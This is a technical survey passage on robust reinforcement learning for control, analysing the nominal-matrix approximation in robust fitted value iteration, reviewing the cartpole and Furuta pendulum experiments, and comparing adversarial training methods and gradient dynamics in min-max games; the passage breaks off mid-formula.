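The nominal action is often better when the disturbance is milder. If the motor's actual strength is 1 + ξ, choosing u = 1 earns Δξ + ½Δ² more than choosing u = 1 − Δ. This difference is positive whenever ξ is above −Δ/2, which covers three quarters of the adversary's range. On an undisturbed motor, the nominal action gains Δ²/2, the same amount it loses in the worst case.

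The picture changes once Δ reaches b. The worst-case payoff of an action u is

φ(u) = u − Δ|u| − ½u²

φ has a kink at u = 0, with slope 1 + Δ on the left and 1 − Δ on the right. When Δ is below 1, both slopes are positive and the best action lies to the right of the kink. Once Δ reaches 1, φ no longer rises to the right, so the best action is u = 0. The adversary can now disconnect the motor, and the saddle point pairs u = 0 with ξ = −1. The nominal-matrix controller still plays u = 1 and loses Δ − ½.

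For smaller disturbances, the controller could avoid the loss by applying the formulas twice. It would compute u = 1, find the adversary's reply ξ = −Δ, and recompute its action with the weakened motor, which gives 1 − Δ. But when Δ is above 1, the second pass can lower the worst-case payoff. At Δ = 1.5, it gives u = −0.5, with a worst-case payoff of −1.375, compared with −1 for u = 1.

### A bound for any number of motors

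The general bound needs the action cost g to be strongly convex with some constant c > 0, which means that g curves upwards at least as much as a quadratic does:

g(v) ≥ g(u) + ∇g(u)ᵀ(v − u) + ½c‖v − u‖² for every u and v

Let ū be the nominal-matrix action, so that ∇g(ū) = B(θ)ᵀp, and let ξ* be the adversary's exact best response to ū. Write d = (B(θ + ξ*) − B(θ))ᵀp for the error in the controller's estimate of what its actions are worth. Strong convexity then gives, for any other action v,

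H(v, ξ*) ≤ H(ū, ξ*) + dᵀ(v − ū) − ½c‖v − ū‖²

The right-hand side is largest at v = ū + d/c, where it exceeds H(ū, ξ*) by ‖d‖²/(2c). No action can therefore beat ū by more than this against ξ*. The best worst-case payoff cannot exceed the best payoff against the single disturbance ξ*, so

loss rate ≤ ‖(B(θ + ξ*) − B(θ))ᵀp‖²/(2c)

The result is a rate because H measures payoff per unit of time. For the single motor, it equals p²Δ²/(2c), which is the exact loss when Δ ≤ b. It is zero for disturbances that do not change B, such as a push on the pendulum.

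The proof does not assume a saddle point. It also limits how much better a controller could do by seeing the disturbance first, because the min-max value, too, is at most the best payoff against ξ*. On the tilting platform from the previous section, with a maximum tilt of 30 degrees, the bound is ½sin²30° = 0.125, which is exactly the gap between the values for the two orders of play, 0.991 and 0.866. A controller that has to commit first loses nothing from the approximation on this platform, because the nominal action is already the best first move.

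The bound can greatly overstate the loss for the action cost that Lutter and colleagues use in their experiments, −(2κu_max/π) log cos(πu/(2u_max)). The strong-convexity constant of this cost, c = πκ/(2u_max), is its curvature at u = 0, where the curvature is lowest. The curvature grows without limit as the action approaches u_max. Suppose that κ = u_max = 1, that pᵀB is 10, and that the adversary weakens the motor by 15%. The nominal action is 0.937 and the best action is 0.925. The bound on the loss is 0.72, but the actual loss is only 0.008, out of a payoff of 6.5. Where the value function is steep, the motor runs close to its limit whether or not it is weakened, so a small error in its assumed strength hardly changes the action.

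### From one instant to a whole run

Suppose that V solves the exact game and that the loss rate never exceeds L. Then, whatever the adversary does, a controller that computes its action from V with the nominal matrix satisfies

r + dV/dt ≥ ρV − L

at every instant. Multiplying by e^(−ρt) and integrating over the run shows that the controller's total discounted reward is at least V(x) − L/ρ, provided that the discounted value of the state far in the future vanishes. If the loss rate is at most 0.01 and the discount rate is 0.1, for example, the total loss is at most 0.1.

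*Integral Policy Iterations for Reinforcement Learning Problems in Continuous Time and Space* (Lee and Sutton, 2017) proves the lemma behind this step. For a fixed policy and any differentiable function v, ρv is at most the Hamiltonian at every state if and only if v(x) is at most the reward collected over any stretch of time plus the discounted v at the end of it. Applying the lemma to v = V − L/ρ, with the adversary's policy treated as part of the environment, gives the bound.

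The actual loss depends on which states the machine visits. Zhao, Tang and Yao (2023), in *Policy Optimization for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference in performance between two policies as a sum over states, with each state weighted by the discounted time the new policy spends there. These weights add up to one divided by the discount rate. A high loss rate in states that the machine rarely reaches therefore adds little to the total loss. Their formula is for a single controller in a noisy environment, but it also applies once the adversary's policy is fixed.

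Without discounting, L/ρ is infinite, but one can still add up the loss along the path. In the previous section's one-variable problem, the state moves at the rate (1 + ξ)u and the reward is −x² − u². The exact value function is V = −x²/(1 − Δ), and the best controller plays u = −x. Applying the nominal-matrix formula to this V gives u = −x/(1 − Δ), whose loss rate is Δ²x²/(1 − Δ)². With the weakened motor, x then decays as e^(−t), so the total loss is half the initial loss rate. At Δ = 0.5, this lowers the return from −2x² to −2.5x².

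Robust fitted value iteration does worse than this calculation suggests, because it uses an estimate of V learned from simulated runs in which the controller already uses the approximation.

| Δ | Best controller | Nominal matrix, exact V | Nominal matrix, V learned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.176 | 1.192 | 1.195 |
| 0.3 | 1.429 | 1.520 | 1.581 |
| 0.4 | 1.667 | 1.889 | 2.236 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | no finite value |

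*Worst-case cost of a run that starts at x = 1.*

The error compounds because pushing too hard wastes effort, which makes it more costly to be away from zero. V becomes steeper, and the steeper V makes the controller push harder still. At Δ = 0.15 the total effect adds only 1.6% to the cost. At Δ = 0.5 the equation for V has no solution, and value iteration lowers V forever, even though the simple controller u = −x would finish the task at a cost of 2. If future costs are discounted at a rate ρ, the iteration instead settles at V = −x²/ρ, the value for a controller that never moves.

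Other methods avoid this by keeping the disturbance in the controller's problem, but they need more computation. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a value that depends on the state, the control and the disturbance, and picks the control whose worst-case value is best. For the single motor, that rule would give u = 1 − Δ. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) proposes searching for the worst dynamics before each policy update, so that the update improves the policy on the disturbed machine.

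### When the learned value is still a guarantee

The V that the algorithm learns can be correct even though the controller is not optimal. Once the iteration has converged, V satisfies

ρV(x) = H(x, ū, ξ̂)

where ū is the nominal-matrix action and ξ̂ is the disturbance from the adversary's formula. If ξ̂ really is the worst disturbance for ū, the right-hand side is the minimum of H(x, ū, ξ) over all permitted disturbances. By Lee and Sutton's lemma, V(x) is then exactly what ū earns against ξ̂, and ū earns at least as much against any other disturbance. In the one-variable problem with Δ = 0.15, the learned cost of 1.195x² is the true worst-case cost of the controller u = −1.195x. A designer can rely on that figure, although a better controller would achieve 1.176x².

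*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same idea in discrete time, for an adversary that tampers with the controller's actions. When the controller's policy is fixed, finding its worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the controller is part of the environment. The method evaluates the policy with a Bellman equation that already includes the worst tampering, instead of training an adversary to find it.

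For robust fitted value iteration, the guarantee depends on three conditions:

- The adversary's formula must find the worst disturbance. For the model disturbance, it does so if the motion is affine in the uncertain parameters. Real pendulums don't quite meet this condition, since masses and lengths also appear in denominators.
- The network must fit its targets exactly at every state. If the two sides of the equation for V differ by at most ε, the guaranteed payoff falls by up to ε/ρ.
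- The simulated disturbances must have their full strength. Lutter and colleagues vary the strength of three of the four during training, so their V may overstate what the controller would earn against an adversary that always used its full limit.

### Experiments on a cartpole and a Furuta pendulum

Lutter and colleagues tested the algorithm on two real machines, a cartpole and a Furuta pendulum. In a Furuta pendulum, a motor turns a horizontal arm, and a pendulum hangs from the arm's free end. On both machines, the controller has to swing the pendulum up from rest and balance it. The cartpole's pendulum weighs 127 grams, and its main source of error is friction and play in the gears that move the cart. The Furuta machine's pendulum weighs only 24 grams and its motor is strong, so small errors in the simulator's parameters matter more.

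Each version of the algorithm was trained from five random seeds. The robust version's results varied little between seeds. On these two machines, it learned more slowly than the non-robust version because the adversary worked against it. The table compares the versions that learn from states spread over the whole state space.

| Test | Non-robust success | Non-robust reward | Robust success | Robust reward |
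|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cartpole | 100% | −24.2 | 100% | −27.1 |
| Simulated Furuta pendulum | 100% | −27.7 | 100% | −41.3 |
| Physical cartpole | 73.3% | −143.7 | 100% | −74.1 |
| Physical Furuta pendulum | 100% | −82.1 | 100% | −278.0 |

The robust controller earned less reward in simulation, as expected, since it was designed for disturbances that did not occur there. On the physical cartpole it did much better. Its stronger pushes overcame the friction in the drive and kept the cart centred, while under the non-robust controller the pendulum had to lean noticeably before the cart moved. The robust controller succeeded in all 15 of its runs and the non-robust controller in 11 of 15. If the four failures were distributed at random among the 30 runs, all four would fall to the same controller about one time in ten, so the success rates alone are fairly weak evidence that the robust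 controller is better.

On the physical Furuta pendulum, the robust controller also succeeded every time, but its reward was far lower. While balancing, it chattered, switching rapidly between large pushes in opposite directions. Lutter and colleagues attribute this to small delays in the control loop combined with the pendulum's very low friction. Balancing accounted for about 90% of the robust controller's action cost, compared with 10% for the non-robust one. They report that the robust controller did better when only the swing-up is counted.

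They then changed the pendulums' masses by attaching small weights. To imitate a lighter pendulum, they put the weight on the opposite side of the pivot. The robust controller's state reward, which leaves out the action cost, stayed nearly constant, and its swing-ups looked almost the same at every weight. On the Furuta pendulum, with at least 3 grams added (about an eighth of the pendulum's mass), the non-robust controller failed several times before it could balance. Standard deep reinforcement learning controllers also got worse with added weight, despite training with randomly varied parameters. On the cartpole, the robust controller failed slightly more often with added weight because, after swinging the pendulum up, it could not steady it due to play in the gears.

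An online variant, which learns only from states that its current policy visits, failed on both machines at the full disturbance limits. When Lutter and colleagues scaled all the limits down together, it began to fail above 0.3 of the full limits on the cartpole and above 0.1 on the Furuta pendulum. They explain that the adversary kept the policy from reaching the reward for balancing, so the policy often learned to do nothing, which avoided the action cost.

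The nominal-matrix approximation probably did not cause these failures. At a tenth of the full limits, each parameter is wrong by at most 1.5%, which lowers the single motor's payoff of 0.49 by about 0.0001. The offline variant used the same formulas and learned both tasks at the full limits.

None of the experiments isolates the approximation's effect on performance. The robust and non-robust versions differ only in V, and the tests of weaker disturbances scale all four kinds together, including the two that need no approximation. Measuring this effect directly would require training a second robust controller that computes its action with the disturbed matrix, then comparing the two on the same machine.

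Such a test could also show whether the approximation contributes to the chattering. Lutter and colleagues attribute the strong pushes to worst-case training, and note that traditional robust control also produces controllers that react strongly to small deviations. But in the one-variable problem, the approximation alone accounts for the extra 20% in the push. Reacting more strongly also reduces the delay a controller can tolerate. If the state moves at the rate u and the controller plays u = −kx using a reading τ seconds old, the state settles only if kτ is below π/2, so raising k by 20% cuts the tolerable delay by about 16%. On the real machines, the other disturbances also change V, and the published results don't show how much each contributes to the strong reactions.

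## What other robust learning methods assume about who sees what

Many methods assume that the controller and adversary choose simultaneously, and Lutter and colleagues describe this as a common assumption in earlier work. However, the tutorial they cite as a precedent lets the adversary see the controller's current action. In some other methods, the adversary knows the controller's whole policy, and in others it acts only once, before the run begins.

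### Formulas from the value function

The closest relative of robust fitted value iteration is Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared as a conference paper in 2000 and as a journal article in 2005. Its adversary has no fixed limit. Instead, the controller earns a bonus of γ²|ξ|² for withstanding a disturbance, so the adversary pays for every push, as in H-infinity control. If the state moves at the rate a(x) + B(x)u + D(x)ξ and the action costs uᵀRu, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation gives

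u* = ½R⁻¹B(x)ᵀp and ξ* = −D(x)ᵀp/(2γ²)

Morimoto and Doya write the equation with the maximum outside the minimum. They do not discuss the order, which does not matter because the Hamiltonian is separable. If γ is too small, the penalty on the adversary for pushing is so small that the equation has no solution.

The method also has a version that needs no model of the machine. The controller and the adversary each add random noise to their outputs. When the outcome is better than the value function predicted, the controller shifts its output towards the noise it just tried, and the adversary shifts its output away from its own noise. Both learn at the same time from the same prediction error, and neither receives the other's action.

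Their robust controller could still swing up a simulated pendulum after they raised its mass from 1 kg to 3 kg and its friction coefficient from 0.01 to 0.3. But on the original pendulum, it needed more swings than the standard controller.

### A learned adversary that sees the state

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* replaces the formulas with two trained networks that receive only the state as input and randomise their actions. The usual way to solve such a game is to recompute an equilibrium at each learning iteration, which is rarely feasible with continuous actions. Pinto and colleagues instead improve one policy at a time. They justify this by saying it takes less computation, but they do not argue that a real disturbance would act independently of the controller's current action.

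The argument for using an adversary is that a modelling error affects a machine like an extra force. For some errors, that force depends on the controller's current action. If a motor is 15% weaker than the simulator assumes, the missing force is 15% of whatever the controller requests. An adversary that sees only the state can imitate this exactly if the controller is deterministic, because it can learn which action goes with which state. If the controller randomises, the adversary can match the missing force only on average. Extra friction is easier to imitate because it opposes the machine's motion, which is part of the state.

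Controllers trained this way earned more reward than standard ones on four of the five simulated machines, even without a disturbance, and about the same on the fifth, the pendulum. None of the tests varied what the adversary could see, so they don't show whether having both players choose simultaneously helped.

### Disturbed actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) describes two ways an adversary can interfere with the controller's actions. In the probabilistic model, the machine carries out the controller's action u with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action ξ with probability α, as if someone occasionally shoved it. In the noisy model, the machine always carries out the blend (1 − α)u + αξ, as if a constant force were acting on it.

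Let F(v) be the reward for carrying out action v now plus the discounted value of what follows. The expected payoff is then

- probabilistic model: (1 − α)F(u) + αF(ξ)
- noisy model: F((1 − α)u + αξ)

The probabilistic payoff is separable, so the order of moves makes no difference and the controller gains nothing by randomising. Tessler and colleagues prove that this holds for the whole game. Their algorithm alternates between finding the best controller against the current adversary and improving the adversary by one step. Each is an ordinary single-agent problem, and the values converge to the value of the game.

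In the noisy model the two actions can interact, and Tessler and colleagues prove that the controller may have to randomise. For example, let α = ½, let both actions lie between −1 and 1, and let F(v) = v². If the controller plays any fixed u, the adversary cancels it with ξ = −u, and the payoff is 0. If the controller instead picks 1 or −1 by flipping a fair coin, the average payoff is (1 + ξ²)/4, which is at least ¼. This only works if the adversary can't see the result of the flip before it acts, since otherwise it would cancel the action again.

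In the noisy model, if F is concave, the controller can do as well with one fixed action as with any mixture, and Sion's theorem applies as long as the adversary can randomise. A reward that penalises effort tends to make F concave, but the value of the next state may not be concave.

Tessler and colleagues used deterministic networks in their experiments with both models, and they acknowledge that this is only a heuristic for the noisy model. Both models did better than a standard learner on most of the simulated machines. The noisy model was more sensitive to the training settings, though the experiments don't show whether the deterministic networks caused this. The probabilistic model did worse than the standard learner at balancing a pendulum, possibly because the adversary was too strong for that task.

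Tessler and colleagues also reversed the training schedule so that the adversary received more updates than the controller. Performance fell, although the theory predicts the same result under both schedules in the probabilistic model. They suggest that the controller may have had too few learning steps, or that the stronger adversary may have caused training to settle early on a poor solution.

### Disturbed observations

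An adversary can also deceive the controller without acting on the machine. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) study an adversary that sees the true state s and shows the controller a nearby state instead. The controller chooses its action based on the false state, but the machine's next state depends on that action and the true state s.

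Within each step, the adversary acts first. But it knows the controller's policy, so it can predict how the controller will respond to each false reading and choose the most harmful one. The controller is the leader because it commits to its policy before the adversary chooses its false readings.

For a fixed policy, a Bellman equation gives the strongest adversary, and repeated updates converge to its solution. Choosing the policy is harder because, after an attack, two states that call for different actions can look the same to the controller, which then has to use the same action probabilities in both. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an adversary gets no reward under attack, while acting at random still gets some. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best from every state, since improving the result from one state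 can worsen it from another.

Zhang and colleagues bound the loss from an attack by a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that a false reading can cause (the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Two policies' total rewards cannot differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 1%. They use the bound mainly to motivate their training method, which penalises the controller for acting differently in neighbouring states. They found that simply training on attacked observations was often unstable or gave little protection.

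The observation disturbance in robust fitted value iteration does not change the sensor reading, so the controller never has to deal with two different states that look the same.

### An adversary that sees the current action

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for proving that a machine can stay safe. It computes the states from which a disturbance could force the machine into an accident despite the best possible control. Lutter and colleagues cite a tutorial on the method, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), as a precedent for simultaneous choice.

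In the tutorial, the controller chooses a signal u(·), which specifies its action at every moment of the run. The adversary chooses a strategy σ, a rule that turns the controller's signal into a disturbance signal σ[u]. The strategy must be non-anticipative:

If two control signals u and û agree up to time s, then σ[u] and σ[û] also agree up to time s.

(Both kinds of agreement may fail at a set of instants with zero total length.) The adversary can react to the controller's current action but not to its future actions. Bansal and colleagues call this an "instantaneous informational advantage".

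The value of the game is the minimum over strategies σ of the maximum over signals u of the payoff from u and σ[u]. With the minimum on the outside, the adversary might seem to commit first. However, it commits only to a rule, and the rule can respond to the controller. At a single instant,

min over rules σ, max over u, of H(u, σ(u)) = max over u, min over ξ, of H(u, ξ)

because the adversary's best rule picks the worst ξ for each u. The tutorial's Hamiltonian is accordingly the max-min one, in which the controller moves first.

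Bansal and colleagues want a guarantee that covers every possible disturbance, so they let the adversary see the controller's current action. This ensures that the calculation includes the disturbance that happens to be worst for that action. They do not assume that a real disturbance, such as wind, watches the controller.

The tutorial is therefore not a precedent for simultaneous choice. It matches one part of robust fitted value iteration, where the formula for the model disturbance takes the controller's action as an input. But the tutorial's controller picks the action with the best worst-case outcome, and the nominal-matrix approximation does not guarantee that choice.

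Simultaneous choice and the tutorial's model give the same value if Isaacs' condition holds. A guide by the CMU Intent Lab illustrates the separable case with two cars avoiding a collision. Each car's steering and acceleration appear in their own terms of the Hamiltonian, so each driver can choose the best input from the state and the value gradient alone. For non-separable problems, the guide describes the adversary's advantage as small and the resulting unsafe set as slightly more conservative. The advantage can be much larger. In the game where the state moves at the rate cos(u + ξ), it lowers the average final position from 0 to −1.

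### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still differ in what they let the adversary see. In their 2025 work on quadrotors, Lee and Lee distinguish games in which the players alternate from games in which they act simultaneously, and adopt the simultaneous kind without giving a reason. They make both policies deterministic functions of the state and look for a saddle point without showing that one exists.

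*Taming the Adversary*, by Lee and Lee, keeps this order of play but changes the payoff. An unconstrained adversary can overwhelm the controller during training, so the adversary instead maximises the controller's total cost divided by the total squared disturbance. This rewards it for doing a lot of damage with small disturbances. But if the task has a cost even without a disturbance, the ratio grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks to zero, so an exact saddle point cannot exist. H-infinity control avoids this by starting from a state in which the undisturbed cost is zero.

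The controller's update in this method also treats the total disturbance as if it depended only on the adversary's policy, although the adversary's pushes depend on the state and the controller influences which states the machine visits. The envelope theorem does not justify ignoring the controller's influence, because that influence is direct and would exist even if the adversary's policy never changed. The trained controllers were still more robust than standard ones to outside forces and changed machine parameters in simulation.

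*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to solve reachability problems with too many variables to solve on a grid. It defines the adversary's strategy as non-anticipative without justifying this choice. The choice does not affect the Hamiltonian, because the control and the disturbance enter the motion through separate terms, and each player's optimal action depends only on the state and the value gradient.

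Teoh and colleagues improve the network by sampling many control sequences against an adversary that follows the current value gradient, then sampling disturbance sequences against a controller that follows the same gradient. Their discrete-time formula for the game puts the minimum over whole disturbance sequences outside the maximum over control sequences, which, taken literally, would let the controller see the entire disturbance in advance. They do not solve the formula in this form, and when they sample one player's sequences, the other player reacts to the state during the run.

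Some games have a natural order. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, study games in which only one player can act in each state. If r is the reward to the player whose turn it is, the value to that player satisfies

V(s) = max over a of the expected value of r ± V(s′)

with a plus sign if the same player moves next and a minus sign otherwise. Since nobody chooses unseen, finite games of this kind have deterministic saddle points under mild assumptions. Anderson and colleagues defend the model with examples such as board games, an evader who cannot act while cornered, and a network defender who can publish patches only at certain times.

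Their model does not fit the pushed pendulum, where both players act at every instant. A designer could split each time step into two turns, but the second player would then see the first player's action. Who goes first could therefore change the result if the problem isn't separable.

In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) also have the controller move first. A world model is a network that learns from data, such as camera images, to predict the results of a robot's actions. Their adversary replaces each prediction with a worse but still plausible one. The adversary's network receives the robot's action as an input, and each action has its own set of plausible outcomes, as in an (s,a)-rectangular problem. They justify the worst-case objective by the need for actions that work under any disturbance, but do not compare it with simultaneous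 play.

One of Seo and Bajcsy's test problems shows why the order of play can matter. A car drives at constant speed, and a disturbance can reverse its steering command, as with the motor that had two possible wirings. An adversary that sees the command can always turn the car the wrong way, so near an obstacle the safest choice may be to drive straight. A controller that knew about the reversal before choosing its command could compensate for it. In 1,000 simulated runs, the car failed 3.8% of the time with their safety filter and 11.4% of the time with a filter that considered only the average prediction. On a real robot arm, their filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

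| Method | What the adversary knows when it acts | Controller's policy | Solution sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morimoto and Doya | State | Deterministic, plus noise for exploration | Solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation |
| Pinto and colleagues | State | Randomised | Nash equilibrium |
| Tessler and colleagues, probabilistic | State | Deterministic | Nash equilibrium |
| Tessler and colleagues, noisy | State | Randomised in theory, deterministic in the experiments | Best worst case |
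| Zhang and colleagues | True state and the controller's policy | Either; some problems require randomising | Good performance against a best-responding adversary |
| Bansal and colleagues | State and current action | Deterministic | Max-min value |
| Lee and Lee, both methods | State | Deterministic | Saddle point |
| Teoh and colleagues | State and current action | Deterministic | Max-min value |
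| Anderson and colleagues | State, which reflects all earlier moves | Deterministic | Saddle point |
| Seo and Bajcsy | State and current action | Randomised during training | Max-min value |

### An adversary that acts only once

The adversaries in the table can all act repeatedly during a run. In *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026), the adversary acts only once, choosing a hidden condition at the start that then stays fixed. The test case is Battleship, where the adversary places the ships and the learner fires at squares until it has sunk them all.

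The adversary fixes the ship layout first, and the learner can only infer it from hits and misses. Since the game has finitely many layouts and policies, max-min equals min-max if the learner can randomise over policies and the adversary over layouts. The adversary has good reason to randomise, because a learner that knew the layout could sink every ship without a miss.

Ahuja defends the restriction by pointing out that many real uncertainties do not change in response to what the learner does. For example, a diagnostic system may face an unknown fault, and a robot may have an unknown physical parameter. By contrast, the model disturbance in robust fitted value iteration can make a pendulum heavy at one moment and light at the next, although a real pendulum's mass stays fixed. An adversary that must choose once should lead to less cautious policies, but they will not be protected against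 conditions that change during the run.

Learners trained only on uniformly random layouts needed an average of 10.3 more shots when the ships were spread out. Including shifted layouts in the training reduced this gap to 3.1 shots. Ahuja also alternated between training the learner and training an adversary to choose the layouts, but this worked as intended only when the adversary was trained enough to become a serious opponent.

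## Training the two policies at once or with one anticipating the other

The amount of training the adversary gets between the controller's updates matters in adversarial training generally, not only in Ahuja's Battleship game. A policy is usually a network with thousands of parameters, which training adjusts in small steps along a gradient. The two policies can step at the same time or take turns, and one can learn faster than the other. The controller can also follow the total derivative, which includes how its step changes the adversary's response. These choices affect whether training converges and which solution it reaches.

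### Four ways to take a step

Let each policy have a single parameter, u for the controller and ξ for the adversary, and let the controller's total reward be

f(u, ξ) = ½u² + 2uξ + ξ²

The adversary's best response is ξ = −u, so the controller's reward is φ(u) = −½u². A controller that commits first should therefore choose u = 0, and the adversary then chooses ξ = 0. This pair is not a Nash equilibrium, because if ξ stayed at 0, the reward would be ½u² and the controller would gain by moving u away from 0 in either direction.

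Suppose both players take gradient steps at the same time, with step size η for the controller and τη for the adversary:

u ← u + η(u + 2ξ)

ξ ← ξ − τη(2u + 2ξ)

When the steps are very small, the two parameters behave like a linear system whose matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (−2τ, −2τ). This system converges to zero if its trace, 1 − 2τ, is negative and its determinant, 2τ, is positive. Training therefore converges only if τ > 1/2, meaning that the adversary learns more than half as fast as the controller. If the adversary is slower, the parameters diverge, and at exactly half the speed they circle zero forever.

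A controller that follows the total derivative adds the reaction term, here −(2u + 2ξ), to its direct gradient, u + 2ξ. The sum, −u, is the slope of φ and does not depend on what the adversary is currently doing. The controller therefore moves u toward zero, and training converges however slowly the adversary learns.

With steps of a practical size, there is also an upper limit on the adversary's speed:

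| Update, with η = 0.1 | Values of τ for which training converges |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 0.56 to 11.1 |
| Alternating steps | 0.45 to 9.1 |
| Simultaneous steps, controller follows the total derivative | above 0, up to 10 |

Taking turns helps a slow adversary a little, because it responds to the controller's new parameter instead of the old one, but this benefit vanishes as the steps shrink. A very fast adversary overshoots its best response, so the controller needs smaller steps when the adversary learns faster. With simultaneous steps, the controller's step size η must stay below 0.5 when the players learn equally fast and below 0.112 when the adversary learns ten times as fast.

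Taking many steps per turn is riskier. Suppose the adversary trains until it reaches its best response, ξ = −u, and the controller then takes N steps of size 0.1 while ξ stays fixed. The controller ends up at (2 − 1.1ᴺ)u. Seven steps bring it almost to zero, but twelve take it to −1.14u, which is farther from zero than where it started, and the distance grows with each round. This happens because the controller's reward has no maximum against a fixed disturbance, so the controller keeps moving in the same direction for as long as it trains.

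In a zero-sum game, the envelope theorem implies that the reaction term vanishes once the adversary reaches an interior best response, so the term corrects only for an adversary that has not yet reached one. To first order, adding the term gives the controller the gradient it would get if the adversary first took a Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a local quadratic approximation. Anticipating the adversary therefore gives the controller the same gradient as training the adversary for longer.

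### Where training can settle

Jin and colleagues argue that local Nash equilibria are the wrong target for adversarial training, because the designer picks a policy or classifier first and the disturbance comes afterwards. They propose local minimax points instead, where the adversary cannot do better with a small change, and the controller cannot improve its worst case with a small change if the adversary may reply anywhere in a neighbourhood that shrinks to nothing as the controller's change does. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) notes that every local saddle point is a local minimax point. The reverse is false, since the origin in the example above is a local minimax point but not a saddle point.

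Jin and colleagues also prove that as τ grows without limit, the points where simultaneous gradient steps can settle are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. A designer can't program an infinitely fast adversary, but *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) shows that a finite ratio is enough. Each strict local minimax point has a threshold τ* above which training is stable at that point. No other point that meets the paper's regularity conditions has such a threshold.

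With one parameter per player, the required ratio follows from the trace of the matrix. Training is stable at a strict local minimax point if

τ > f_uu / f_ξξ

where f_uu and f_ξξ are the second derivatives in each player's own parameter. In the example above this gives ½. Jin and colleagues illustrate their definition with a payoff that becomes u² − 5uξ + ξ² when the signs are reversed. Its threshold is 1, so two players who learn equally fast would circle forever in the limit of small steps. An example by Fiez and Ratliff with four parameters has a threshold of 2. At a strict local saddle point f_uu is negative, so any ratio works.

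Training can also settle at the wrong point if the adversary learns too slowly. One example is the payoff f = −u² + 2uξ − ½ξ². At u = 0 the payoff is −½ξ², so ξ = 0 is the adversary's worst choice. Simultaneous steps still converge to (0, 0) when the players learn equally fast, because the controller keeps pulling the adversary back. The point becomes unstable once the adversary learns more than twice as fast as the controller. If the controller follows the total derivative, its slope is 2u and it moves away from the point at any ratio of learning rates.

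These results apply only near a solution. A designer also can't use them to work out in advance how fast the adversary must learn, since τ* depends on the curvature at a solution that training has not yet found.

### A linear system that training can destabilise

In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) tested the training scheme of Pinto and colleagues on linear systems with quadratic costs. In these games, every point where both gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium, so both orders of play have the same solution and any failure must come from the training. The researchers also used exact gradients, which rules out sampling noise as a cause.

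Their main example has one state variable. In this example the controller minimises the cost:

x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15ξ

cost per step = x² + u² − 2.0736ξ²

The controller plays u = −Kx and the adversary plays ξ = −Lx, so each policy is a single number. Without control, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 per step. Any K between about −8.2 and −3.8 stabilises the undisturbed system. The Nash equilibrium is K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

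Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0. Although the state shrinks by 37% per step with these values, an adversary training against this K can raise the cost without limit. L keeps growing until the state no longer settles. The cost is then no longer well defined, and training cannot continue.

K = −4.6 lacks robust stability, which means that the cost of a run starting from x = 0 stays below the penalty on the adversary's disturbance. The H-infinity norm is the square root of the largest possible ratio of cost to penalty, so it must be below 1. It is 1.33 at K = −4.6 and 0.75 at the equilibrium. Only values of K between about −6.7 and −4.9 meet this condition, roughly two fifths of those that stabilise the undisturbed system.

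Training can fail even from a robustly stable start if each player trains for too long in its turn. At K = −6.6 the norm is 0.95, and 100 adversary updates bring L to the exact best response, −2.56. When the controller then trains against this fixed L, it makes the system unstable, even with extremely small steps. With L fixed, the adversary incurs a penalty of about 13.6x² per step, which counts in the controller's favour, so the controller can do better by letting the state grow. Its problem against this fixed adversary therefore has no optimum, as in the example with twelve steps per turn.

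Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that a double loop avoids both failures. The adversary trains to its best response, the controller takes one small step, and the adversary trains again. If the first K is robustly stable, every later K is too, and the controller converges to the equilibrium with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N steps. The steps are natural policy gradients, which rescale the ordinary gradient by how much the policy's states vary. The controller's gradient can leave out the adversary's reaction, by the envelope theorem, because the adversary is already at its best response.

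In their simulations, simultaneous steps of equal size also converged from most robustly stable starts, though they have no proof of this. Some schedules in which the adversary took several steps per controller step failed even from a robustly stable start, so extra adversary training does not always help unless it reaches the best response. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a related danger in systems that are hard to stabilise, where a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller and can make the final policy less robust.

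When the initial K is a poor starting point, Zhang, Hu and Başar first adjust it without an adversary to reduce the H-infinity norm. Starting again from K = −4.6, they lowered the norm below 1 and then switched to adversarial training with one step per player, which converged to the equilibrium.

### An adversary with a different objective

Huang and colleagues' method, RRL-Stack, changes the adversary's objective so that it does not simply minimise the controller's reward. It also changes the controller's update, which makes it harder to tell which change helps.

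Let θ be the controller's parameters, ψ the adversary's, J the controller's return and G the adversary's objective. The controller follows

∂J/∂θ + (∂²G/∂θ∂ψ)(λI − ∂²G/∂ψ²)⁻¹ ∂J/∂ψ

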